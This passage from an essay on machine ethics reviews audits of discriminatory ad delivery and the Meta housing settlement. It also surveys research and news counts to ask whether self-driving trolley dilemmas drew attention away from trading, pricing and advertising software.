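Advertising software can treat people unequally without anybody intending it, because the result of an auction depends on all the bidders. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an engineering firm will pay up to 5 cents to show a job advertisement to any adult, and that its bidding software has no information about gender. When a man opens a web page, the next-highest bid is 4 cents, from a games company, so he sees the job advertisement. When a woman opens the same page, a cosmetics company bids 6 cents, so she sees that company's advertisement instead.

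Now suppose the firm raises its limit, and that it can show the advertisement to a man for 4 cents and to a woman for 6. It gives its agent $40 and tells it to reach as many people as possible. The agent does this by showing the advertisement to 1,000 men and no women. If it had to reach men and women equally, it could reach 400 of each (400 × $0.04 + 400 × $0.06 = $40), and 200 fewer people would hear about the job.

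Click predictions can have a similar effect. Many platforms charge for clicks and rank each advertisement by its bid multiplied by the estimated chance of a click. A $1 bid scores 5 cents for a person with an estimated 5% chance of clicking and 3 cents for a person with a 3% chance. If the platform estimates that women rarely click on engineering jobs, fewer women will see them, whatever it costs to reach them. An outsider who sees only the advertisements cannot tell whether the cause was the predictions, the price of reaching women, or an advertiser's choice to target men.

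### Audits of advertising systems

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney searched for her own name and saw an advertisement suggesting that she had an arrest record. For *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), she then searched for more than 2,000 real names on Google and on the Reuters website, where Google also placed advertisements. Some of the names began with first names given mostly to black babies, and others with first names given mostly to white babies. Many of the results came with an advertisement for Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records. On the Reuters site, 60% of the company's advertisements for black-identifying names contained the word "arrest", compared with 48% for white-identifying names. The often repeated figure of 25% comes from this comparison, since 60 is 25% more than 48. The wording did not depend on whether the person had been arrested.

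Sweeney could not say who was responsible. Instant Checkmate told her that it gave Google the same wording for groups of surnames, regardless of first name. Google's software learned which version of an advertisement attracted more clicks and showed that one more often. If people clicked on advertisements containing "arrest" slightly more often after searching for a black-identifying name, the software could have amplified that difference without a biased instruction from anyone.

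Amit Datta, Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta automated this kind of test in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2015). Their program, AdFisher, opened 1,000 fresh browsers and set the gender on Google's advertising settings page to male for half and female for the other half. All the browsers then visited the same job-hunting sites, and AdFisher recorded the advertisements they received on a news site. Advertisements for a career-coaching service that promised jobs paying over $200,000 appeared 1,852 times for the simulated men and 318 times for the simulated women.

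AdFisher assigned the genders at random and treated the browsers identically in every other way, so only the gender setting or chance could have caused the difference. To test for chance, the researchers shuffled the labels "male" and "female" among the browsers many times, and a gap as large as the real one turned up very rarely. But all three explanations for the gap remained open: the coaching service might have asked for men, Google's software might have predicted more clicks from men, or other advertisers might have paid more for women.

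Researchers could rule out the first explanation by placing advertisements themselves. For *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), the marketing professors Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker placed an advertisement for careers in science and technology on Facebook in 191 countries and asked Facebook to show it to both men and women. It reached over 20% more men than women. Women who saw it were more likely to click than men, so the software had no obvious basis for predicting that women would be less interested. Lambrecht and Tucker found instead that advertising to women cost more, especially to younger women, whom other advertisers value as customers. This is the mechanism in the example of the engineering firm, observed in a real advertising campaign.

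In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues tested the role of prediction. They bought several Facebook advertisements at once with the same budget and target audience, varying only the content. Reaching women cost the same for every advertisement in the set, so price alone could not explain why some reached more women than others. Among 11 types of job, advertisements for lumber workers reached an audience that was 90% male, and those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female.

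Facebook reported where the people who saw an advertisement lived, but not their race. Ali and colleagues therefore used North Carolina's voter records, which include race, to build audiences with white voters from some areas and black voters from others, so that they could infer viewers' race from their location. The audience for the lumber advertisements was 72% white, while the audience for advertisements for taxi drivers was 75% black.

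In one test, the researchers made photographs aimed at stereotypically male or female interests almost transparent, so that users saw a blank white square but a computer could still read the image. The "male" pictures still went mainly to men. Users could not have been reacting to the pictures, so Facebook's software must have classified the images automatically and used the result to decide who should see them. The job figures are extreme examples rather than estimates for advertising in general, but this test shows that the platform itself contributed to the skew.

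These audits tested software that affected real people, whereas Calvano and colleagues studied pricing programs they had built themselves. But Calvano and colleagues could read every entry in their programs' tables, so they knew what each program would do in any situation. Sweeney and the later auditors saw only how the software responded to the inputs they chose, on the days they tried it. An audit can establish that changing one input changes the result, and a good design can rule out some possible causes. It cannot show that a system is fair in cases nobody tried, and a company can change its software the following week. Estimating the total harm would require the company's records, because outsiders don't know how many people saw each advertisement or how many would have applied for the job.

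### The settlement with Meta

In March 2019, the US housing department accused Facebook of breaking the law against housing discrimination, partly through the software that decided who saw an advertisement. The case ended in June 2022, when the Justice Department sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, and settled on the same day. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under that law. It also gave up a tool that found people who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and agreed to change how it delivered housing advertisements.

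The resulting software, the Variance Reduction System, compares the people who have seen an advertisement with the whole audience the advertiser chose. If women make up half the audience but only 40% of those reached so far, the system adjusts later bids to close the gap. It does the same for race, using statistical estimates for groups instead of a label for each user. Meta had to meet numerical targets, and an outside reviewer checked its results.

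Of these cases, this one comes closest to what the founders of machine ethics had in mind, because engineers put a moral principle into a working system that applies it to each new case. In James Moor's terms, the system is probably still an implicit ethical agent, since it does not reason about why the gap matters. Housing regulators and lawyers brought the system about, helped by journalists and auditors who had documented the problem.

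### Economists, lawyers, privacy researchers and the fairness conferences

Economists ran the pricing simulations and the petrol study. Competition lawyers had written about colluding software earlier; Clark and Ershov cite 2015 articles by Ezrachi and Stucke, and separately by Mehra. Sweeney was best known for research on privacy, and Datta, Tschantz and Datta published in a privacy journal. The wave of lawsuits against RealPage began in late 2022, soon after an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. In *How States Are Taking on Algorithmic Pricing*, Morgan (2026) credits ProPublica with showing how the software let landlords coordinate rents. Few of these people called themselves machine ethicists. However, this list covers only well-known studies and could omit less famous work by machine ethicists.

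Researchers presented much of the work on unequal treatment at a new series of meetings. In December 2014, Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organised a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, alongside a large machine learning conference in Montreal. The workshop became annual and led to a separate conference, first held in New York in February 2018 and now called FAccT. At these meetings, computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists discussed systems that firms and governments were already using to grant loans, select job applicants and advise judges.

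Kate Crawford and Calo, writing in *Nature* in October 2016, saw that year's workshop as a promising sign. They complained that there were still no agreed methods for assessing the lasting effects of deployed systems on people, and that thought experiments had dominated public debate. They thought the trolley problem gave a "narrow frame for moral reasoning" about driverless cars and left out whether the money spent on them would be better spent on public transport. They also argued that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from deployed systems, but offered no evidence that anyone who wrote about trolleys or superintelligence would otherwise have audited advertisements.

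Besides auditing software, the fairness researchers proposed definitions of fair treatment that a programmer could write into code, and by 2016 some had proved that several attractive definitions usually conflict. The engineering firm faces a conflict of this sort, since its agent can spend the $40 to tell more people about the job or to tell men and women equally, but not both. By Allen and colleagues' definition, deciding which the agent should do is machine ethics, even if the people who work on it publish at a conference with a different name.

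## Counting papers and news stories

For *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* (2021), Martinho, Herber and two colleagues at Delft University of Technology searched Scopus and Google Scholar for papers on the ethics of driverless cars. They paired "autonomous vehicles", "self driving" or "driverless" with "ethics" or "moral". They collected 720 records, removed 324 duplicates, and dropped others that were off the subject or not available in full. That left 238 papers, of which 43 reported data and the rest were theoretical. More than half of the 238 referred to the trolley problem.

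A paper that mentions the trolley problem once, to dismiss it, counts the same as a paper about nothing else, and by 2020 several scholars had argued that the problem got too much attention. The researchers also took only the first five pages of Google Scholar results, which probably favoured papers that were already widely cited. Still, few topics come up in more than half the papers in their field, so this is strong evidence that the trolley problem dominated the ethics of driverless cars.

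Every search phrase named a vehicle, so the count could not have included a paper on the ethics of high-frequency trading. It shows what people wrote about once they had chosen to study cars, but it is not evidence about the choice between cars and trading.

Martinho and colleagues also read 86 business and technical documents from 29 of the 66 companies that had permits to test driverless cars in California by June 2020. None of the documents addressed a trolley-style dilemma, though some alluded to extreme traffic situations. The companies seemed to want to limit their legal liability, mainly by following traffic rules and avoiding collisions, much as Casey had predicted in 2017.

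The companies' silence is weak evidence that their engineers thought the dilemma unimportant. The companies wrote these documents for investors, customers and regulators, and after the headlines about Mercedes in 2016, carmakers had good reason to avoid the subject in public.

### Systems that machine ethicists built

Machine ethicists who built systems rarely built them for cars. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) looked for papers that described a machine programmed with ethical principles, in enough detail for somebody to build it. They searched eight databases for "implementation" plus any of seven names for the field, such as "machine ethics", "artificial morality" and "robot ethics". They then followed up related work by the researchers they had found and ended up with 49 papers.

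This search is a fairer test than one confined to vehicles, because it named no application. A program that traded shares ethically could have turned up as easily as an ethical car. Sorting the 49 papers by the domain that Tolmeijer and colleagues gave each one produces these totals:

| Domain | Papers |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 6 |
| Cars | 2 |
| Home care | 2 |
| Military | 2 |
| Professional engineering | 1 |
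| Finance, pricing or advertising | 0 |
| No particular domain | 36 |

Tolmeijer and colleagues begin their survey with examples of jobs that machines were taking over: driver, credit assessor, doctor and soldier. The 49 papers include systems for driving, medicine and war but none for assessing credit, as critics of machine ethics would expect.

More surprisingly, only about 4% of the papers were specifically about cars. Three times as many were about medicine, partly because of the Andersons' MedEthEx and EthEl. The survey's rules partly explain why the figure for cars is so low. Tolmeijer and colleagues left out purely theoretical papers and papers that reported people's moral judgements without using them in a machine. This excluded most of the philosophy of driverless cars, the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, and the Moral Machine results.

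Some of the 36 general papers also involve trolleys, because researchers often used the trolley problem to test machines that had nothing to do with transport. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, calls it the most popular dilemma for evaluating such systems. A researcher describes the two tracks to the program and treats the expected resolution as a sign that the method works. Other dilemmas in use involve a robot that must decide whether to enter a burning room to save an object without knowing its value to its owner, and a health-care robot that could lie to a patient to encourage exercise.

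A search for "trolley problem" will therefore find both papers about cars and papers that use the dilemma as a benchmark. Counting them together would overstate how much of machine ethics was about driving, though it would fairly measure how far the thought experiment had spread.

Nallur selected prominent work for the survey rather than searching systematically. The survey's table of techniques covers 11 systems: six for robots or simulated robots, one for a pilotless aircraft and four that were only software. Those four were general methods, such as one for choosing a consistent set of rules, and none set prices. Yet Nallur's first-page examples of machines whose decisions affect people's lives include transport systems that set ticket prices according to demand. Like Wallach and Allen, Nallur evidently knew about commercial software.

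*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024), a later survey, did find a financial system. It reviewed work published before January 2024 on teaching machines ethical behaviour through trial and error. The simulated traders and sellers in the studies by Goldstein and by Calvano and colleagues also learned this way, so markets would have been a natural subject. The search returned 605 results, and the reviewers kept 62 according to their introduction, or 48 according to their account of the method.

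Vishwanath and colleagues describe one paper that uses a simulated financial market, Byrd's *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), which deals with the kind of manipulation that had worried Wellman. Two papers describe training a program to play Pac-Man without eating the ghosts. Four more, all by one team, use a game in which the program finds rubbish in its way and has to learn to put it in a bin instead of throwing it at others. Byrd presented the spoofing paper at a conference on AI in finance, and Vishwanath and colleagues warn that machine ethics papers are scattered across so many outlets that no review is likely to find them all.

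Finance specialists have also written about ethics under other names. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Critical Societal Domains* (2024) reports that many ethical guidelines for AI in finance have appeared in recent years, and the examples it cites date from 2021 to 2024. Most of these guidelines therefore came too late to fill a gap in 2012.

These surveys are fairly good evidence that people who built ethical machines paid little attention to trading, pricing and advertising. They are much weaker evidence that the field focused on cars, since most builders had no particular application in mind, and those who did chose medicine more often than cars.

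### Cars and prejudice in the news

For newspapers, the answer depends on whether one counts technologies or moral problems. Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević (2020), in *AI in the headlines*, searched a news database for English-language articles in which "artificial intelligence" or a similar term appeared within two words of "ethics", "moral" or the like. The search covered the start of 2013 to October 2018. Removing duplicates and irrelevant articles left 254, just over half of them from 2018.

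Driverless cars came up in 53 of the articles, more than any other specific technology. Autonomous weapons were next with 30. Software for trading, pricing and advertising is not among the ten most common types, though some of it may be among the rarer of the 36 technologies the researchers recorded.

The most common moral problem, however, was prejudice, which came up in 57 articles, many of them about algorithms biased against minorities. Privacy came up in 55 and safety in only 19. Sweeney and the other auditors had documented this sort of prejudice in advertising, so journalists wrote about the kind of harm that ordinary software causes, though they seldom used advertising as the example. The 53 articles that mentioned cars may not all have discussed dilemmas.

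The self-driving dilemma may still have been the example that came to mind first. In a 2014 article on the morality of thinking machines, the *Financial Times* described a driverless car that could escape an oncoming lorry only by swerving into pedestrians. When asked for an example of an ethical problem with everyday AI in NC State's interview *Talking About How We Talk About the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Allen Coin, one of the three researchers, began with a car that has lost its brakes and must hit either a child or an adult, then turned to prejudice in hiring software. In the researchers' count, prejudice had come up slightly more often than cars of any kind.

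The search terms also affected the count. A reporter covering the flash crash had no reason to use the terms "artificial intelligence" and "ethics" together, and the crash came before the search period. The search missed stories about cars too. Ouchchy and colleagues ended up with no articles from 2013, when *Wired* and the *Atlantic* published Patrick Lin's articles on the ethics of driverless cars. Their count is therefore a reasonable guide only to stories explicitly presented as being about AI and ethics.

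Broader counts of AI news suggest that dilemmas were a small part of it. For *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) sampled 399 of 2,485 articles that mentioned artificial intelligence in five US newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018. Business was the main topic in about 35% of the sample. Ethics was the main topic in 25 articles, or 6%, but it was becoming more common as a secondary topic and appeared in 26.8% of the 2018 articles, up from 8.1% in 2017.

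Chuan and colleagues did not separate articles about cars from those about trading software, and their sample apparently includes only about six articles from 2010, the year of the flash crash. Business was also the main subject in Britain, where nearly 60% of AI articles in six news outlets over eight months were about companies' new products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*.

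### Algorithms and robots in Austria

The largest of these news studies, *Covering Technology Risks and Responsibility* (Brantner and Saurwein, 2021), used a broader set of search terms. Brantner and Saurwein searched Austrian newspapers, magazines and broadcast news from 1991 to 2018 for the German terms for automation, robots, algorithms and artificial intelligence. They found 45,034 articles and drew a random sample of 1,500, of which 1,176 gave one of the four subjects more than a passing mention. The last column below is calculated from their percentages.

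| Main subject | Articles | Share that mentioned a risk | Articles that mentioned a risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 666 | 31.8% | 212 |
| Automation in general | 219 | 43.4% | 95 |
| Artificial intelligence | 177 | 48.0% | 85 |
| Algorithms | 114 | 61.4% | 70 |

Articles about algorithms were almost twice as likely as articles about robots to mention a risk, and about five times as likely to say who was responsible for a problem or ought to fix it (35.1% against 7.1%). The gap in risk coverage is far too large to be due to chance in sampling. These findings are evidence against the idea that the press was fascinated by robots and did not notice the harm done by ordinary software.

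The Austrian sample had nearly six times as many articles about robots as about algorithms. An article about algorithms was more likely to mention risks than one about robots, but in total 212 articles mentioned the risks of robots and only 70 mentioned the risks of algorithms.

Neither row of the table measures exactly what is in dispute. Brantner and Saurwein attribute the critical tone of articles on algorithms to a growing debate about bias and secrecy, and several of their examples concern social media. They do not say how many of the 114 articles were about trading or pricing. The articles about robots presumably include many on factories and few on unavoidable crashes. The study is good evidence that journalists did not neglect the risks of software in general, but they could still have neglected trading software.

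### How to test for crowding out

None of these counts tracks whether individual authors moved from one subject to another, so they can support the claim that attention was unequally divided, but not that work on driverless cars displaced other work. Martinho and colleagues remark that ethicists of transport used to discuss "less sensational issues", such as fairness in pricing. A drop in papers on fair pricing after driverless cars arrived would at least suggest displacement, but Martinho and colleagues did not count those papers.

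A better test would cover 2006 to 2020. Marcus published the essay about the school bus in November 2012, so 2006 to 2012 could serve as the period before the dilemma became popular and 2013 to 2020 as the period after. The researchers would search titles and abstracts only, which would exclude most passing mentions, and would use the same databases for every subject:

| Subject | One of these | And one of these |
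|---|---|---|
| Self-driving dilemmas | "self-driving", "driverless", "autonomous vehicle", "autonomous car" | "trolley", "dilemma", "Moral Machine" |
| Commercial software | "algorithmic trading", "high-frequency trading", "algorithmic pricing", "dynamic pricing", "online advertising", "ad delivery" | "ethics", "moral", "fairness", "discrimination", "manipulation", "collusion" |
| Military robots | "military robot", "autonomous weapon", "drone" | "ethics", "moral" |

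The list of moral terms for commercial software has to be longer, because people who study it often avoid the word "ethics". Sweeney's paper has "discrimination" in its title, and the paper by Datta, Tschantz and Datta has "privacy". Researchers could test the search on known papers like these. If it missed several, they would need to add terms before counting anything.

They would also need to define a machine ethicist, perhaps as anybody who had published two papers by the end of 2012 that matched the seven names used by Tolmeijer and colleagues. Business ethicists would be a sensible comparison group, since they lived through the same growth in automated trading but had less reason to take up trolley problems. The first result would be a difference between two changes:

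D = (M after − M before) − (B after − B before)

M is the number of papers on commercial software per 100 machine ethicists per year, and B is the same figure for business ethicists. Suppose, with invented figures, that M rises from 1 to 2 while B rises from 3 to 7. In absolute terms, the increase among machine ethicists is 3 papers smaller (D = 1 − 4 = −3). In proportional terms, the gap is much smaller, because M has doubled and B has grown by a factor of 2.33. Matching that growth would have brought M to 2.33, only a third of a paper more than it reached. The researchers should decide which comparison they mean before they see the data.

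Even a clear shortfall could have other causes, such as business ethicists caring more about the flash crash. Following individuals would be more convincing. For each machine ethicist whose first paper on self-driving dilemmas came out between 2013 and 2017, the researchers would count that person's papers on commercial software in the three years before it and the three years after. They would then make the same count over the same years for a machine ethicist with a similar career and similar earlier interests who never wrote about the dilemmas.

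Suppose 50 people who took up the dilemmas went from 12 papers on commercial software to 4, while 50 matched people who did not went from 12 to 10 (these figures are also invented). The extra fall of 6 papers would be evidence of crowding out. If both groups fell to 4, the dilemmas probably did not cause the fall. If the first group wrote more about commercial software than the second, the dilemmas may have brought people to the subject. Matching cannot remove every difference between the groups, because people already tired of finance might be more likely to take up cars.

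The search includes military robots to test the method. Lin says they dominated robot ethics until 2013, so some authors probably moved from drones to cars. If the method could not detect that move, its failure to detect a move away from trading would be little evidence that no such move happened.

The biggest difficulty is that hardly any machine ethicists had written about trading by 2012, so few had work on it to give up. Crowding out would then consist mostly of papers that nobody started, including those by students choosing a first subject. Publication records contain no trace of these papers, but funders' records might. A funder that can pay for ten projects and chooses six about dilemmas has only four grants left for everything else. Its rejected applications would show whether anybody had asked for money to study trading, pricing or advertising software.

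## Explanations for the imbalance, tested on comparable cases

Cars and trading software differ in almost every respect that might explain why one got more attention. Crashes kill people, philosophers already had a puzzle about them, and anybody can ask the public what a car should do. Trading software usually costs people money, has no famous puzzle, and runs on secret code. Comparing only these two cannot show which difference mattered. Technologies that share only some of these features with cars make a better test.

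Machine ethicists built almost nothing for finance, pricing or advertising, and journalists writing about AI and ethics mentioned driverless cars more often than any other technology. Both outcomes need explaining, and philosophers may choose research topics for different reasons than editors choose stories.

### A ready-made puzzle

By 2012 philosophers had been varying trolley cases for 45 years, and psychologists were using them in experiments. Joshua Greene's team scanned people's brains in 2001 while they judged such cases, and Marc Hauser's team later put trolley cases on a website and collected thousands of answers. Anyone who replaced the trolley with a car could use the existing arguments, method and results, while someone writing about a trading program first had to work out what the moral question was.

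Patrick Lin accepted in a 2018 email to Maya Indira Ganesh that he was technically the first to link the trolley problem explicitly to self-driving cars, but said he was building on earlier work (Allen and colleagues had opened a 2006 paper with a runaway trolley). He thought the link was so obvious that someone else would eventually have made it. Ganesh reproduced the email in a doctoral thesis on the ethics of driverless cars. Lin had also considered several ways to adapt the five-against-one case to robot cars, and he judged the most plausible to be one in which a person is driving at first and the programmer must decide whether the car should intervene. He apparently started with the trolley problem and then looked for a driving scenario that fit it.

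The Moral Machine's creators were not specialists in the trolley problem. Jean-François Bonnefon had written a psychology thesis on artificial intelligence and then moved to more traditional questions, as he explained in Politique Internationale's *The autonomous car*. Iyad Rahwan was a computer scientist. According to Lester, the ethics of self-driving cars was a favourite topic in their regular phone calls with Azim Shariff. The trolley problem is well known and takes little training to use, so it could have attracted newcomers as well as philosophers.

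If this was the reason, machine ethicists should have taken up any machine that fitted an established moral puzzle and left the others alone.

### Identifiable victims

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling observed that the death of a particular person arouses anxiety, guilt and awe, but that most of this disappears when the death is only a statistic. In the 1980s, Americans sent over $700,000 to help "Baby Jessica", a child who had fallen down a well in Texas. If people generally respond this way, five pedestrians in a car's path will trouble them more than the loss of a tenth of a cent on every share trade.

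The effect of identifying a victim is difficult to test, because telling people who the victim is also tells them something about the victim, such as age or sex. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, avoided this problem in an experiment with students who each started with $10. Half of them lost the money by drawing a card, and each of the others could give some of theirs to one of the losers. Some givers drew the recipient's number just before deciding how much to give, and the rest drew it just after. Both groups knew the recipient only as a number. Those who drew the number before deciding gave an average of $3.42, and those who drew it after gave $2.12.

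In a second experiment, held in public places around Pittsburgh, people who had earned $5 for a survey could donate some of it towards a house for a poor family. They gave an average of $2.93 when the charity had already chosen the family and $2.33 when it was going to choose later, although nobody learned which family it was.

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports a larger gap from a stronger contrast. People who saw a picture and a short description of a hungry girl gave $2.83 out of $5, while people who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.17. Learning about the effect reduced donations to the girl to $1.36 and hardly changed donations in response to the statistics ($1.26).

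Later studies have found much less support for the effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, records that Maier and colleagues repeated this last experiment and found no effect. They estimated that identifying the victim explained 0% of the variation in giving, with an upper bound of 0.3%. In 2016 Lee and Feeley had already combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found a correlation of only 0.05, with almost none in the largest studies. A repeat of Kogut and Ritov's well-known experiment with 1,835 Americans also failed to find the effect.

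The original experiments fit the self-driving dilemma imperfectly, because the boy on the crossing is a type of person and not yet a particular boy. In Small and Loewenstein's first experiment, he would correspond to the recipient whose number the giver has not yet drawn.

Small and Loewenstein list other reasons why people might care more about an identified victim: the details are vivid, the harm is certain, someone is easier to blame, and the victim is the whole group at risk. Earlier research had found strong support only for the last. A disease that kills 100 people seems more disturbing when only those 100 were at risk than when a whole country was. A dilemma in which all five pedestrians die resembles the first case, and a market loss spread over millions of savers resembles the second. This effect may help explain why dilemmas are gripping, but it is different from the effect of identification.

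If identifiable deaths explain the imbalance, researchers should have studied machines that can kill and neglected those that cause many people small losses. Hilary Allen's remark that safety was less prominent in discussions of financial algorithms than of cars is consistent with this explanation, but also with most of the others.

### Cheap surveys and secret code

Bonnefon and colleagues paid participants a total of $482, before Amazon's fees, for the surveys behind their *Science* paper. A psychologist could start a dilemma survey right away, without connections to a regulator. Kirilenko and colleagues could study the flash crash in detail partly because they had worked for the regulator that held the trading records.

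Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, come close to confirming that convenience mattered. Driverless cars might change urban land use and commuting, but predictions of these effects rely on simulations that are very sensitive to their assumptions. They write that it was "more feasible" to study consumers' attitudes. Bonnefon also told Politique Internationale that the team knew the Moral Machine would be most useful if they could base it on an "ultra-popular, even viral, questionnaire".

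These are some of the best available statements from people who chose the topic, though they made them years later, and the 2025 article argues for more research of the same kind. Feasibility explains why they studied opinions about cars instead of actual traffic, but not why they chose cars over prices, because surveys about prices are just as cheap. In 1986 Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published a survey in which 82% of Canadian respondents thought it unfair for a hardware shop to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm. Anybody could have built a website to ask the public hundreds of similar questions about pricing agents.

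Researchers could also run experiments with self-interested software. Rahwan and colleagues describe studies from about a decade earlier in which people played games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma with software agents, and were less likely to cooperate with them than with other people. Secrecy was only a partial obstacle. Audit studies had tested advertising systems without access to their code, though this took much more work than a survey.

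On this explanation, researchers should go wherever outsiders can get data cheaply.

### Subjects that already had experts

Other specialists were already studying trading, pricing and advertising software, so machine ethicists might have concluded there was little to add, or worried about reviewers who knew far more about markets.

But cars had experts as well. The US government has set safety standards for them since the 1960s, and road safety has its own engineers, statisticians and lawyers. Medicine has regulators and a profession of ethicists, yet it was the most common application among the ethical machines Tolmeijer and colleagues reviewed. The Andersons chose medicine partly because its ethicists already agreed on many cases. Existing experts can therefore attract machine ethicists as well as put them off, at least when the experts are ethicists.

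If this explanation is right, machine ethicists should have avoided technologies that already had regulators and scholars of their own.

### One choice or many programs

A self-driving dilemma has one machine, one choice and a death that follows from it, so a philosopher can ask what the car should do. In the flash crash, thousands of accounts were trading at once, and few individual orders were clearly wrong. A philosopher studying the crash would first have to decide whether to ask about the fund's program, the fast traders, the firms that withdrew or the exchanges.

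In *What Is an Autonomous Vehicle?* (2024), Ganesh finds the same preference within the debate on cars. People picture a car that makes ethical decisions internally, like one of James Moor's explicit ethical agents, which Ganesh calls "a seductive idea". Driving also depends on city planning, public transport, energy companies and insurers. Ganesh thinks this wider view is hard to advance while people keep imagining AI as a replacement for an individual human. The sociologist Jack Stilgoe likewise calls self-driving cars "misnamed", because assumptions about social needs and which problems are solvable have shaped them.

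In *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*, published by Justice Everywhere, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich lists some of the neglected problems. A driver with little to do will find it hard to stay alert and take over in an emergency, and a passenger in a driverless taxi could tamper with its hardware. Himmelreich considers these problems ethical, though people often do not see them that way.

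In 2018 an Uber test car in autonomous mode killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Stilgoe and Mladenović (2022), in *The politics of autonomous vehicles*, attribute the crash to decisions by managers and engineers about acceptable safety and about the balance between false alarms and missed hazards. Ignoring doubtful objects, such as a possible plastic bag, spares passengers unnecessary braking, but a car that ignores too many will eventually hit somebody. Engineers choose this balance in advance, as they do for the credit card company's fraud checks.

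Ethicists preferred the dilemma to handovers, tampering and false alarms, which also concern driverless cars. The appeal of a single choice and the availability of a ready-made puzzle can both explain this preference. The existence of car regulators and the fact that cars can kill people cannot, because they apply to all of these topics.

If researchers were drawn to dilemmas because they involve a single choice, they should have paid more attention to machines that decide one case at a time than to systems whose harm comes from many programs or many small decisions.

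### Competition for public attention

Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk proposed a general model of such choices in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988). They treated public attention as a scarce resource that problems compete for in "public arenas", such as newspapers and legislatures. Each arena has a limited "carrying capacity", set by constraints such as the number of pages in a newspaper or the hours a committee can meet. A problem needs sustained drama to keep its place. The arenas are linked, so success in one helps a problem get into the others.

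Hudson's *Celebrity status* quotes a summary by Geels and Penna in which a few problems become celebrities, a larger number get some attention because professionals and activists keep them alive, and most get hardly any. The severity of a problem therefore need not determine how much attention it gets.

The self-driving dilemma is a good example of linked arenas. It went from *Science* to the newspapers and Obama's interview in *Wired*, which the researchers then cited in *Nature*. The Moral Machine also supplied a nearly endless variety of dramatic scenarios, whereas the flash crash was over in an afternoon.

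Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991) point out in *AIDS in the 1980s* that theories like this one mainly describe the first burst of coverage and are less useful for explaining coverage that lasts. The limit on capacity can also rise. A radio programme with room for four technology stories a month must drop another story to run one about dilemmas. But the number of articles about AI and ethics was growing quickly by 2018, so dilemmas could gain attention without taking it from trading software.

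There is plenty of evidence that the press rewarded work on the dilemma with attention. In *Moral Machine*, Rahwan lists more than 30 selected reports and interviews about the *Science* paper, in outlets from the *New York Times* to *Le Monde*. The philosopher Jason Millar, who had written about a car that must hit either a child or a tunnel wall, told Ganesh that he, Lin and the engineer Noah Goodall divided up interview requests "just to deal with the volume". He thought the media had shaped the subject more than scholars had, but admitted that he and Lin had helped promote it.

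Journalists also had more reason to write about carmakers than about trading firms, which rarely launch products for the public. The Reuters Institute found that a third of the British articles on AI it examined relied on industry sources, nearly twice as many as relied on academics. One article in eight mentioned Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla.

Evidence about the carmakers is mixed. Stilgoe and Mladenović argue that a narrow debate about ethics suits developers because it concentrates on rules inside the car rather than rules governments might impose from outside. An executive at a technology company told one of the two in 2018 that the question for regulation was "do we kill the nun or the baby?" Himmelreich, then a philosopher at a Silicon Valley company, told Ganesh that big technology firms like having academics around and "like to be seen to be learning stuff". Lin advised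 car companies.

Other people in the industry dismissed the subject. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* quotes Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's cars, who said that he and his colleagues had never had to choose between a baby in a pushchair and a grandmother. It also quotes Joshua Greene, who said manufacturers stay silent because people will criticise a car whether it sacrifices its passengers or protects them, so a company gains little by publishing its principles. Mercedes had drawn such criticism in 2016. Few companies wanted to take part in a debate about dilemmas, though they may have preferred it to one about regulation.

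There is even less evidence about funders. Michael Wellman's grant shows that some money was available for research on trading agents, but nobody seems to have compared successful grant applications with unsuccessful ones.

If publicity and money were the main cause, machine ethicists should have followed them to other subjects too.

### Trains, weapons, a court score and a bestseller

Driverless trains are the closest real equivalent to the trolley in the trolley problem. Lille in France has run metro trains without drivers since 1983, and by 2018 about 40 cities had fully automated lines. In 1993 a driverless train in Osaka failed to stop at the end of the line and injured around 200 passengers. Allen and colleagues had expected trains to be an early test for machine ethics, and *What Is an Autonomous Vehicle?* mentions a similar forecast by Wallach and Allen covering both trains and cars.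 Yet none of the ethical machines in Tolmeijer and colleagues' survey was specifically for trains, and public debate about them never came close in size to the debate about cars.

One reason may be that railway engineers removed nearly all of the dilemma that Foot's tram driver faced. A driverless train cannot choose its track, because a central system sets and locks the points well before it arrives. The train can only speed up or brake, and tunnels, fences and platform doors keep most people off the track.

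By contrast, ethicists were debating autonomous weapons before armies used them widely. These weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) puts them first in its list of well-discussed examples and cites 2008 work by the roboticist Ronald Arkin. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each attack against the laws of war before allowing a weapon to fire. In 2013, campaigners launched an international effort to ban such weapons, and in 2014 diplomats began discussing them at the United Nations in Geneva.

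Military lawyers already had a large body of rules about whom a soldier may attack and how much harm to civilians is excessive. These rules gave machine ethicists a worked-out theory to program, though not a trolley problem. The machine also had a clear choice between firing and holding fire. The armed forces paid for research too, including reports Lin wrote for the US Office of Naval Research.

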